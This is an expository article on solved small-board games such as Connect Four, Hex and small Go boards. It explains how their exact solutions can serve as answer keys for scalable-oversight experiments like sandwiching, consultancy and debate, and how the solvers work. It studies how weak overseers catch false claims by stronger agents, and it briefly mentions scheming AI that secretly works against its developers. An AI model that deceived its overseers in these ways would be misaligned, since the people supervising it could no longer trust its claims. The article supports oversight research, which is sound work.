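# Solved small-board games as exact ground truth for oversight experiments

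## What a solved game offers an oversight experiment

A solved game is one for which somebody has proved what happens when both players play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw. People have solved games such as Connect Four and checkers mostly out of interest in the games themselves and in search algorithms. AI safety researchers can also use the solutions as an answer key for oversight experiments, which test whether a weaker judge can tell when a stronger system is right.

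### The missing answer key

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Supervision can mean labelling answers as right or wrong, providing the reward signal a model learns from, or writing critiques. Models already write vast amounts of code, for example, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic) warns that if they come to write millions of lines too complicated for people to parse, it could become very hard to tell whether they are acting as intended.

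Most proposals give the judge some help. The judge is the *overseer*, who may be a person or a program. The stronger player or model being judged is the *agent*, and the rules by which the overseer gets help are an *oversight protocol*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two common protocols. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and replies to the overseer's questions. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several more, including self-critique and market making, in which one debater keeps producing whatever argument will most change the overseer's mind.

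To test a protocol, an experimenter has to count how often the overseer ended up right, which requires knowing the right answer even when the overseer does not. Nobody knows the right answers on the tasks people actually worry about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how strongly an experiment on one specially built model bears on whether a different AI system is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Experts are likely to disagree about such judgments, so there is no agreed answer to grade an overseer against.

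### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), suggested a way round this called "sandwiching". The researcher picks a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. For example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and clinicians afterwards judge how well they did.

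Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version of Cotra's design. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of some 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept anyone from reading the stories in full. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone, and up to 36 points above their unaided scores. No experts took part in the marking, because both question sets come with correct answers. Bowman and colleagues present this as a simplification of Cotra's design. A solved game can also replace the experts, because it too provides correct answers.

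Sandwiching requires a model that is more capable than its overseers but less capable than the experts who mark the answers. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how easily the first condition can fail. In each group of five, one participant did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also outperformed the model. They excluded both participants from the results, since a judge who outperforms the model cannot stand in for a weak overseer. The second condition fails once a model overtakes the experts, because their marks are no longer trustworthy and an error in the answer key looks just like an error by the overseer.

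A solved game gives the experimenter a source of correct answers that the agent cannot outplay. A *solver* is a program that proves the result of a position instead of estimating it, and no player can do better than perfect play. The experimenter can therefore make the agent as strong as training allows and still know who was right about each position. In a single trial, the agent might look at a Connect Four position, name a move and claim that it wins. The overseer, who is too weak to work this out alone, hears the agent's reasons, and perhaps a rival's objections, and accepts or rejects the claim. The experimenter then checks the verdict against the solver, which the overseer can never consult. This can be repeated over as many positions as the statistics require, with almost no work per label.

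In an oversight experiment, the experimenter can withhold a game's clear signal of success from the overseer and use it only for marking. Cotra thought this signal made Go a poor case study for alignment, because training on wins and losses alone can draw out everything a program like AlphaGo Zero is capable of, so nobody has to work out how to elicit it. That objection concerns training the agent, not testing the overseer. In the same passage, Cotra observes that AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, and an oversight experiment needs this gap between the agent's ability and the overseer's. Cotra's preference for "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice still has some force, because a game with one provable answer per position leaves out the part of oversight in which people disagree about what a good answer would be.

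### Exact value

The games have two players, who take turns. There is no chance involved, both players can see the whole board ("perfect information"), one player's gain is the other's loss, and every game ends. Each position has an *exact value*, which is the result (win, loss or draw) when both sides play perfectly from it.

That definition sounds circular, because perfect play seems to presuppose that the players know the values already. Working backwards from the end of the game removes the circle. The rules fix the value of a finished game. Any earlier position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, and otherwise it is a draw. Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the standpoint of the player whose turn it is. The rule then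 fits on one line:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\,\bigl[-V^*(s_a)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ runs over the legal moves, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and a win for the opponent is a loss for the player who just moved. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of this equation, with terms for rewards and discounting, and calls the practice of always valuing a position from the viewpoint of the player to move the negamax convention.

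A small tree illustrates the rule. White is to move and can go left or right. Black has two possible replies to either move, and the game ends after Black's reply.

| White's move | Black's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left | first | White wins |
| Left | second | Black wins |
| Right | first | draw |
| Right | second | White wins |

The calculation runs from the bottom up. After Left, Black picks the second reply and wins, so that position is worth +1 to Black. After Right, Black's best reply draws, so that position is worth 0. White's values have the opposite sign, so Left is worth −1 to White and Right is worth 0. The larger value, 0, is the exact value of the starting position, so White should play Right and the game is a draw.

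Suppose an agent claims that Left wins for White in the same tree, and supports this by showing the line in which Black gives the first reply. Every move in that line is legal and White wins at the end, but the claim is false because Black has another reply that stops White from winning. An overseer who does not look for that reply will wrongly accept the claim. Anybody can check all four endings in this tree, but in a game with billions of endings the overseer must rely on someone else to point out the reply that refutes the claim.

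Some solvers return more than the result. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a Connect Four solver that gives each position a score whose sign shows who wins and whose size shows how soon. A win scores higher the sooner it comes, and a loss counts as less bad the longer the loser can delay it.

### What "solved" means

*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) gives the now-standard definitions of the three senses in which a game can be "solved".

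A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when the value of the starting position is known, even if nobody knows a strategy that achieves it. Hex, played on a diamond-shaped board, is the standard example. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy on every board with equal sides, although this proof doesn't show what it is.

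A game is *weakly solved* when we know a strategy for both players that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. Checkers was weakly solved in 2007, and perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw (Müller, 2023, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*). A game is *strongly solved* when we know such a strategy for every legal position, as we do for tic-tac-toe. Allis also requires, for both levels, that the strategy run on reasonable resources, typically a modern computer and a few minutes per move. Without that requirement, chess would count as weakly solved, since searching its whole game tree would in principle produce such a strategy.

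An oversight experiment needs a strong solution rather than a weak one, because its answer key must cover arbitrary positions. A player who has weakly solved tic-tac-toe can always get a draw but may not know how to exploit an opponent's blunder, because blunders lead to positions that the strategy may never have had to consider. Experimenters need those positions, where someone has made a mistake and the overseer has to notice it. A complete table of values would work as the answer key, and so would a solver fast enough to evaluate any position that comes up. The Connect Four solver that Boige and colleagues used takes less than a second for any position.

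### Hex, Connect Four and Go

Hex is one of three games that recur in this work. Players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and the first to join their two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move or leave the board. People usually play on an 11×11 board, but the rules work at any size, so the difficulty is easy to vary.

Connect Four is played on an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high. Players take turns dropping a disc into a column, where it falls to the lowest free space. The first player to get four of their discs in a line horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and a full board with no such line is a draw. A player never has more than seven moves to choose from, but the game has about 10¹² possible positions.

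In Go, the players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19×19. A group of stones with no adjacent empty point is captured and removed, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Captures free up points for new stones, so a game can last more moves than the board has intersections. Hex and Connect Four must stop when the board is full.

### Strong agents and how to rate them

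An oversight experiment on a board game needs an agent that plays well, and AlphaZero is the usual method for training one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which starts from random play and needs no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of how the game will end, $v$. A tree search then simulates many short continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely or that have led to good positions so far, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried. The number of times the search tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$.

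The program plays whole games against itself in this way and records each final result $z$ as +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which provides better targets for the next round. Within 24 hours of training, Silver and colleagues had programs that played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The chess program lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. But $v$ is still an estimate. An AlphaZero program can be nearly unbeatable and still misjudge a particular position,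 and nothing in its output marks the positions it misjudges. So it can serve as the agent, but the answer key has to come from a solver.

The usual measure of how much stronger one player is than another comes from chess tournaments. The Elo system gives each player a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score when the two meet, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

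$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91, or ten points scored for every one conceded. Elo is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which every player has a positive strength $\gamma$ and A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes, Elo is proportional to the logarithm of that strength. Setting $R=400\log_{10}\gamma$ turns the Bradley-Terry probability into the Elo formula for expected score.

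*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes two weaknesses of Elo ratings. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. This fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information. Elo is also purely relative, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of its predictions. A solved board fixes the second weakness. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero, so that every other player's rating shows its distance from perfect play. Even so, a rating summarizes many games and cannot show whether a claim about a given position is true. In an oversight experiment, Elo can express the *capability gap* between overseer and agent, but checking the overseer's verdicts requires exact position values.

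### The trouble with size

Only small Go boards have been solved. In November 2023, the largest on Müller's list of solved sizes was 5×6, or 30 points, and 6×6 was among the open challenges. The full 19×19 board has 361 points. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol on the full board by four games to one (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). For ten years, machines have been making moves on that board that the best human players struggle to assess, and no solver can determine which of those moves are correct.

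Boige and colleagues faced the same limit when comparing training methods. On Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, they could measure exactly how far each program's estimates were from the truth. For 9×9 Go they had no practical solver, so they used matches against another strong program. Such matches show which program plays better but give no absolute measure of how well either plays.

The difficulty is greater for oversight than for game programming. Where a solver exists, an overseer can consult it instead of relying on the agent. Oversight matters where no solver exists, but there the experimenter also lacks exact answers to check the overseer against. Results from small boards are therefore useful mainly for what they imply about larger ones, and that inference needs its own evidence. Jones found that the playing strength of programs on small Hex boards predicts their strength on larger ones,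 which gives some reason for hope. But playing strength is a property of the agent, and an overseer's accuracy need not change with board size in the same way.

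## How small boards are solved, and where exact answers stop

A program can find exact values in two ways. It can work backwards from the finished games until every position has a value, which produces a complete table, or it can search forwards from one position, doing only the work needed to prove that position's value. A table takes a lot of storage, while a search takes time for each new position. Connect Four is small enough for either method. Hex on a 7×7 board has far too many positions for a table, but a search can still value them one at a time. In Go, search can solve boards only up to about 30 points.

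### Searching Connect Four

Most Connect Four solvers use alpha-beta search, which returns the same value as the full bottom-up calculation but skips moves that cannot change the answer. In the four-ending tree from the previous section, suppose the program searches Right first and finds that White can draw. If it then searches Left and checks Black's winning reply first, it can reject Left without checking Black's other reply, because White would prefer the draw. In a larger tree, the program uses two numbers, alpha and beta, to track the result each player can already guarantee, and it abandons any branch that cannot improve on them.

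The program would have saved nothing if it had started with Left or with Black's weaker reply, so the order in which it tries moves matters a great deal. A game with $b$ moves in every position that lasts $d$ plies (a ply is one move by one player) has $b^d$ endings. If the search always tries the best move first, it needs to look at only about $2b^{d/2}$ of them, so it can go about twice as deep for the same effort. In Connect Four, central columns and moves that threaten to complete a line are good guesses for the best move.

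Two other techniques save repeated work. Players can reach the same position by different orders of moves, so the program stores the values it finds in a *transposition table* and looks them up when a position recurs. An *opening book* holds precomputed values for early positions, which would need the deepest searches.

James Allen and Victor Allis each weakly solved Connect Four in October 1988 by finding a winning strategy for the first player. *John's Connect Four Playground* describes how Tromp then solved it strongly. Tromp used about 40,000 hours of workstation time to compute the value of every position after eight plies, and stored the results as an opening book. A search from any later position takes only seconds.

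The solver that Boige and colleagues used, written by Pascal Pons, combines alpha-beta search with a transposition table and an opening book, and takes less than a tenth of a second for most positions. *Kite* (ecosyste.ms), the documentation of a newer solver, gives timings for Pons's program with the opening book switched off. It averaged 4.6 microseconds on easy endgames, 3.2 milliseconds on medium-difficulty middlegames and 5.5 seconds on hard openings, where it visited about 66 million positions for each one it solved. The book therefore matters mainly in the opening. Kite, also without a book, took 234 million evaluations and 34 seconds on a desktop computer to solve the empty board. The game has about 19,000 times as many positions as Kite made evaluations, which indicates roughly how much less work a weak solution takes than a strong one.

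### A complete table for Connect Four

Connect Four has exactly 4,531,985,219,092 positions on the standard board. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a table covering all of them in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. Until recently, researchers believed such a table was out of reach. It takes up 89.6 GB on disk, or about 0.16 bits per position. A plain list would need at least one bit per position even with only two possible results.

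The compression comes from *binary decision diagrams*. Each diagram represents a set of positions as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board's cells, and the answers determine whether a position is in the set. Positions that lead to the same remaining questions share that part of the chart, so a diagram can describe far more positions than it has nodes, and a program can combine whole sets in one operation without listing their members.

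Böck's program first runs forwards, building a diagram of all the positions that can arise after each ply, up to the 42nd, when the board is full. It then runs backwards, using the rule for exact value to sort each ply's positions into wins, draws and losses, billions at a time.

Much of the progress came from a more compact encoding of the board. The usual encoding uses two variables per cell and one for the player to move, 85 in total. Böck marks the lowest free cell in each column and uses the variables for the cells below it to record whose disc is in each. This requires an extra row but only 50 variables. With the older encoding, the 128 GB of memory was not enough.

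According to the table, the first player wins by starting in the centre column, and the game ends on ply 41 if both sides play perfectly. Starting in either column next to the centre leads to a draw, and starting in any of the other four loses. About 8% of positions after eight plies are draws, and under 2% after twenty. Böck's position counts agree with those that Tromp and other researchers obtained with different programs, which is some protection against programming errors in the answer key.

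A game's exact value on one board size does not reliably predict its value on another. In Tromp's results, the second player wins on 6×6 and 8×8, the first player wins on 7×6, and 7×7 is a draw. An experimenter who knows the answers for one size therefore has to compute them again for any other.

### Proving connections in Hex

Boige and colleagues put the number of positions in 7×7 Hex at about $10^{22}$, roughly two billion times as many as in Connect Four. Even at Böck's rate of compression, a table covering them all would take up around 200 million terabytes. Hex solvers don't need such a table because they can often prove who wins long before either player completes a chain.

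The strategy-stealing argument proves that the first player wins on an empty board with equal sides, but it doesn't show which moves win. *Playing and Solving the Game of Hex* (Henderson, 2010) recounts that John Nash, one of the game's two inventors, was looking for a game with this property. On a board with unequal sides, the player with the shorter distance to cover has a simple winning strategy, even when moving second. That player groups the cells into pairs and answers every move in a pair by taking the other cell.

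The solvers are also based on pairs of cells. Two stones of the same colour form a *bridge* if they do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner can connect the stones by taking the other. A *virtual connection* is any link that its owner can guarantee in this way even if the opponent moves first.

A program can build large virtual connections out of small ones. If A connects to B and B connects to C, using separate empty cells, then A connects to C. The program can also combine weaker links, each of which still needs one move by its owner. If no single cell belongs to all of them, the opponent cannot block them all with one move, and together they form a virtual connection. Once such a connection joins a player's two sides of the board, that player can force a win and the search can stop.

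The same reasoning limits the moves worth considering. Suppose Black could win next turn in several ways, each needing a certain set of cells. White must play in a cell common to all those sets, because any other move leaves Black a way to win. The sets often share only a few cells, so White may have only a handful of moves to check on a board with forty empty cells.

*Inferior-cell analysis* removes still more. A *dead* cell cannot affect who wins, however the players fill the rest of the board. Cells are *captured* if one player can secure all the benefit of owning them, so the solver can colour them in for that player without changing the value of the position. One move *dominates* another if it is at least as good, so the solver can ignore the dominated move.

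People could carry out proofs of this sort before computers could. According to *Solving 7×7 Hex*, Yang and colleagues had solved several openings by hand on 7×7, one on 8×8 and, in 2003, one on 9×9. People still write proofs by hand for smaller boards. One lemma in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) considers a 3×3 board where the opponent has taken a particular cell, and identifies the only move that still gives the first player a winning path. A person can check such an argument because it splits the board into local connections that do not interfere with one another.

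### Proof-number search

A Hex solver still has to decide which unfinished line to examine next, and *proof-number search* sends it where a proof looks cheapest. Every position $n$ carries two numbers. The number $\phi(n)$ is the smallest count of unexamined positions that the solver would have to settle to prove that the player to move wins, and $\delta(n)$ is the corresponding count for proving a loss. A new position starts with 1 for both. The numbers for earlier positions then follow from those of the positions $c$ one move later:

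$$\phi(n)=\min_c \delta(c),\qquad \delta(n)=\sum_c \phi(c)$$

A player needs just one winning move, so proving a win takes only as much work as proving the easiest candidate. To prove a loss, the solver has to show that every move fails, so the work adds up across moves. For example, if one move leaves the opponent three unexamined replies and another leaves only one, the solver would have to refute three replies to prove that the first move wins but only one to prove that the second does. It therefore searches the second, forcing move first.

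Henderson's solver uses a depth-first version that needs less memory, and it initially considers only some of the moves. With the settings that did well in tests, it uses a quick estimate of quality to rank the moves not yet refuted, and starts with the top fifth plus one more. Whenever it proves that one of these loses, it may add another. It declares a position lost only after every move has failed, so the shortcut doesn't weaken the proof. On puzzles with boards eight to ten cells wide, this solver took less than 60% as long as the unrestricted version. When moves were ranked randomly, restricting them more heavily made the search slower.

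Henderson reports that one solved position can give the values of thousands of related positions. This works because a winning strategy uses only some of the empty cells, and the colours of the opponent's stones elsewhere make no difference. The solver also uses strategy stealing during the search. If swapping the colours and reflecting the board leaves a position unchanged, the player to move wins, so moving into such a position loses. This argument lets the solver prove the value of the root without finding a complete strategy, although it can fill in the missing parts later.

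### How far MoHex is perfect

In May 2010, the computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta reported that its solver took 10 minutes to solve all the opening moves on 7×7, 30 hours on 8×8, and up to a month for a single opening on 9×9. A 2009 version had taken almost two weeks on 8×8. The group solved the last of the 9×9 openings in April 2012. In March 2013, it proved that the centre opening wins on 10×10, where researchers now know four winning openings.

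For 7×7, Boige and colleagues used the solver in MoHex, the same group's program, which finds the value of most positions in under a minute on average. This comes close to a strong solution in Allis's sense, but labelling many positions at that speed takes a long time. They tested their programs on 445 Hex positions, compared with 3,000 in Connect Four.

Jones treated MoHex as a perfect player on boards up to 9×9. MoHex normally chooses moves by a sampling search related to AlphaZero's, and its moves are certain to be perfect only when its solver finishes. *Mohex Wins 2015 Hex 11×11 and Hex 13×13 Tournaments* describes a version that ran on 24 processor cores, with four reserved for a proof-number solver that guaranteed a perfect move if it solved the position in the time allowed for that move. Solving a 9×9 position is easy late in the game but can be very slow early on, since Henderson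 reported one to 25 days for most 9×9 openings. An experimenter who wants exact labels on 9×9 should therefore check that the solver finished on each position.

### Go, where the board never fills up

Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved 5×5 Go in 2003 with a program called MIGOS. Black, who moves first, wins the whole board. The proof took 2.7 hours. By 2009 an improved version needed under 15 minutes, and van der Werf and Winands used it to solve most rectangular boards of up to 30 points (*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*). The program combines alpha-beta search with some knowledge of Go, such as a test for groups of stones that the opponent can never capture. These groups limit the possible final scores before the game is over.

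These are weak solutions. The value of a Go position is a score, not just a win or a loss, so a full proof has two halves. On 4×6, for example, one search shows that Black can win by at least 8 points, and another shows that White can hold the margin to 8. A win of the whole board needs only one search, because no larger score is possible. On 5×6, where Black wins by 4, proving that Black wins by at least 4 took 4.5 days and 214 billion visits to positions. Van der Werf and Winands divided the proof that White can hold the margin to 4 by hand among several machines. On 3×10, which also has 30 intersections, they proved that Black wins by at least 6, but two months of search did not establish whether Black can do better.

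Captures make these proofs harder because they allow positions to repeat. In a *ko*, one player captures a single stone, and the opponent could restore the earlier position by immediately capturing the stone just played. The basic ko rule forbids this. Longer cycles remain possible, and rule sets treat them differently. Some have a *superko* rule, which forbids any return to an earlier position. MIGOS normally follows a version of the Chinese rules in which a long cycle ends in a tie if both sides capture the same number of stones.

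Under a superko rule, a move may be legal or illegal depending on how the game reached the current position, so two identical boards can have different values. A transposition table that stores only the board will sometimes return the wrong value. The Go solver MIGOS can store extra information, such as the current ko and the number of passes and captures, but the search then recognises fewer positions as repeats and slows down. On a 1×12 board, van der Werf and Winands found a 38-ply cycle 54 plies into the search.

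The table has another small source of error. To save memory, MIGOS identifies each position by a number computed from it, and two different positions can occasionally share a number. For $M$ positions and $N$ possible numbers, the chance of at least one such collision is about $M^2/2N$. Van der Werf and Winands calculated it as 4 in 10,000 for a search of 500 billion positions, and accepted the risk. Calling a result "exact" therefore requires some trust in the program, so it is worth confirming important results with a second one.

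The final score also depends on the scoring rules. Chinese rules count the points a player occupies or controls, while Japanese rules count surrounded points plus captured stones. The two methods rarely differ by more than one point, but may differ by one point in about half of all games. A claim such as "Black wins by 4" is true or false only under a stated set of rules, so the agent, the overseer and the solver must all use the same ones.

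### Analysis without proof

For several boards, the solver disagreed with values that human analysts had published:

| Board | Black's winning margin, human analysis | Black's winning margin, proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2, depending on the analyst | 4 |

Black can take all 21 points on the 3×7 board, but expert analysts found only a five-point win. MIGOS II also finds the five-point win quickly, at a search depth of 23 plies, and doesn't improve on it until ply 39, when it finds the full win. A search stopped at 30 plies would have given a stable answer that matched the experts' but was wrong by 16 points.

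People have analysed 7×7 Go for decades and generally conclude that Black wins by nine points. Results from strong programs and from opening books made with the engine KataGo match this, but nobody has proved it. A proof needs an answer to every White move at every stage to show that Black wins by at least nine, and an answer to every Black move to show that Black cannot win by more. This includes moves that no sensible player would make. Analysts and engines work efficiently by concentrating on plausible moves, but this leaves the remaining lines unchecked. Van der Werf and Winands observed in 2009 that programs seemed to play close to perfectly on 6×6 and 7×7, and that this was not enough to solve either board.

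The nine-point result is probably right, because modern engines are far stronger than the analysts who misjudged 3×7. But it is a result for the empty board. Oversight experiments need the untidy positions that follow a blunder, which have been analyzed far less.

Even 6×6 has remained unsolved for longer than expected. Van der Werf and Winands estimated that their program would need a few years on 2009 hardware. They warned that this could easily be too low by a factor of 100, but still expected a solution by 2014. In November 2023, 6×6 was still an open challenge on Müller's list.

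### Other solved games

Several other games could supply answer keys. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row on a 6×6 board, and each turn consists of placing a marble and then rotating one quadrant. The game has been strongly solved as a first-player win, but the computation evaluated about $3\times10^{15}$ positions and needed a supercomputer. In *Solving Quoridor*, Slatton solved small versions of Quoridor, a game in which players race across the board and build walls to block each other. A laptop was enough for most versions with up to 28 squares, such as 5×5 and 7×4.

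Othello shows why the level of a solution matters. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of the standard 8×8 game, which is a draw. Boige and colleagues still had no practical way to check arbitrary Othello positions, so they relied on matches against another program. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a level between weak and strong and applies it to 6×6 Othello. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes. That would be enough for an experiment in which a perfect player faces a fallible one, but not for games between two imperfect agents, because the position may lie outside the solution once both have made mistakes.

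### Outcome or distance

Solvers also differ in how much they report. An *outcome-only solver*, such as MoHex or Böck's table used by itself, returns only win, loss or draw. A *distance-reporting solver*, such as Pons's program, also returns how many moves the result takes if the winner wins as fast as possible and the loser delays as long as possible.

An outcome-only solver can check a claim that Black is winning, or that a certain move throws away a win, but not a claim that Black wins within five moves. It also cannot rank two winning moves or identify which losing move puts up the best resistance. Boige and colleagues point out that their Hex solver therefore plays arbitrarily when every move loses. This makes it a lenient opponent, because an agent in a won position may face moves that do little to test it.

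Distances also help to sort positions by difficulty. A win in three moves and a win in fifteen have the same exact value, but an overseer can check the shorter one by hand. Distance is only a rough guide, though, because a long win may consist of obvious forced moves, and a short one may depend on a single move that few people would find. An experimenter who marks every move except the fastest win as wrong also penalizes overseers for correctly accepting slower winning moves.

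Anybody who converts scores to distances should read the definition closely. On the website of Pons, in *Rules of the Game*, the size of a score is "the number of moves before the end of the game". Since quicker wins score higher, the count must run from the winning move to a full board. Kite's documentation spells out the same scale: a score of $n>0$ means that the player to move wins by placing their $n$th-to-last disc. Each player has 21 discs, so with $p$ discs already on the board, the player to move needs

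$$22-n-\lfloor p/2\rfloor$$

more moves of their own. The empty board has a score of 1, which gives 21 moves by the first player. The last of these falls on ply 41, in agreement with Böck's result.

Computing distances need not take longer than computing outcomes alone. In the timings on ecosyste.ms, Pons's program took 5.5 seconds on hard openings, against 5.6 for Fhourstones, an older outcome-only solver by Tromp. On easy openings, where the game ends within 14 moves, Pons's program was almost 600 times faster, probably because a program that looks for short wins finds them before searching longer ones. Fhourstones was about twice as fast on middlegames of medium difficulty. The programs differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate how computing distances affects speed.

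A table of outcomes can also speed up a search for distances. Böck added an alpha-beta search that consults the table to avoid losing moves in won positions. It found the 41-ply win from the empty board in 9.2 seconds, against 128 seconds without the table. Böck then computed distances for all 184,275 positions after eight plies this way, which took about five hours on 16 cores. A distance search is quick anyway for most later positions. Nobody has a comparable table for 7×7 Hex, so experimenters there usually have only outcomes to work with.

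### Why cost explodes with size

Each cell of these boards can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so a board with $k$ cells has at most $3^k$ arrangements, and $k$ grows with the square of the side. Böck's counts for Connect Four rise from 161,029 positions on a 4×4 board to about 70 million on 5×5, 69 billion on 6×6 and 162 trillion on 7×7. Each step multiplies the count by a larger factor, first by about 430, then 990, then 2,340.

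The table below gives $3^k$ as an upper limit where the text has no closer figure. The times in the table were measured on different machines in different years, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Board | Positions | Level of solution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7×6 | $4.5\times10^{12}$ | strong | under 1 second for any position |
| Hex, 7×7 | about $10^{22}$ | close to strong, by search | under a minute on average for most positions |
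| Hex, 8×8 | at most $3\times10^{30}$ | value of every opening | 30 hours for all openings |
| Hex, 9×9 | at most $4\times10^{38}$ | value of every opening | up to a month per opening |
| Hex, 10×10 | at most $5\times10^{47}$ | four winning openings | no comparable figure |
| Go, 5×5 | at most $8\times10^{11}$ | weak | 14 minutes for the empty board |
| Go, 5×6 | at most $2\times10^{14}$ | weak | 4.5 days for half the proof |
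| Go, 6×6 | at most $2\times10^{17}$ | unsolved in November 2023 | none |
| Go, 7×7 | at most $2\times10^{23}$ | analysis without proof | none |

The number of positions is a poor guide to which games are harder to solve. Hex on 7×7 has tens of thousands of times as many positions as 6×6 Go could possibly have, yet a Hex solver values most of them in under a minute. A solver can prove results earlier in Hex because stones never leave the board and a virtual connection can decide the game while much of the board is still empty. In Go, a capture can reopen an area that looked settled. The shape of the board also matters. MIGOS II needed almost two days to solve Go on a 3×8 board, which has 24 points, but only 14 minutes on 5×5, which has 25.

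Pruning delays the steep growth in solving time but does not prevent it. From 7×7 to 8×8 Hex, the upper limit on the number of positions rises by a factor of 14 million, while the Alberta group's solving time rose by a factor of only 180. On the 9×9 board, though, a single opening could take longer to solve than all the 8×8 openings together. Henderson notes that solving arbitrary Hex positions is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and makes a fast method for every board size unlikely. Researchers have solved only some of the openings on the 10×10 board, and the usual 11×11 board has 21 more cells.

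## What theory says a weak judge can check

A judge can sometimes check a claim about a position without being able to evaluate the position itself. Suppose an agent claims a forced win in a Connect Four position with 20 plies left. A beginner may have no idea whether this is true, but knows the rules, can recognise four in a row, and can ask a second strong player to try to stop the win. If that player fails, the beginner has a reason to believe the claim.

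### One line instead of millions

A full proof of the claim has to cover every defence. If each side makes ten of the 20 plies and has seven legal moves at every turn, the proof must include one good move for the agent each time, but all seven of the opponent's. It therefore has $7^{10}$, or 282,475,249, lines. A person checking one line per second nonstop would need about nine years, whereas a debate follows only one line of 20 plies.

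A single line of play proves little if the agent picks the moves for both sides, as with the false claim about the four-ending tree in the first section. In a debate, the replies come from a rival who gains by refuting the claim. If the rival always finds a refutation when there is one, a claim that survives the line is true. The judge relies on the rival's skill at the game and needs only enough skill to see who won.

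Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a general proposal for supervising AI. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One agent's win is the other's loss. The paper's analogy is Go. A novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, but a second copy of the program can play a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the novice only has to count the score. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

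### Debate and PSPACE

To work out what debate could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The agents, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power.

Without any help, $H$ can answer only the questions in the class P, which are those a fast program can solve alone. If Alice may supply one piece of evidence, $H$ can settle every question in NP, where a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. A completed sudoku grid is evidence of this kind. If Bob may then reply, the answer is "yes" when Alice has a statement that $H$ accepts whatever Bob says. Each further statement adds a layer:

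$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

In words, Alice has a first statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$ by Bob, she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until $H$ accepts her answer to the question $q$. The rule for exact value has the same structure. Alice needs only one good move on each of her turns (∃, "there is"), but her claim must hold for every move Bob could make on his (∀, "for all").

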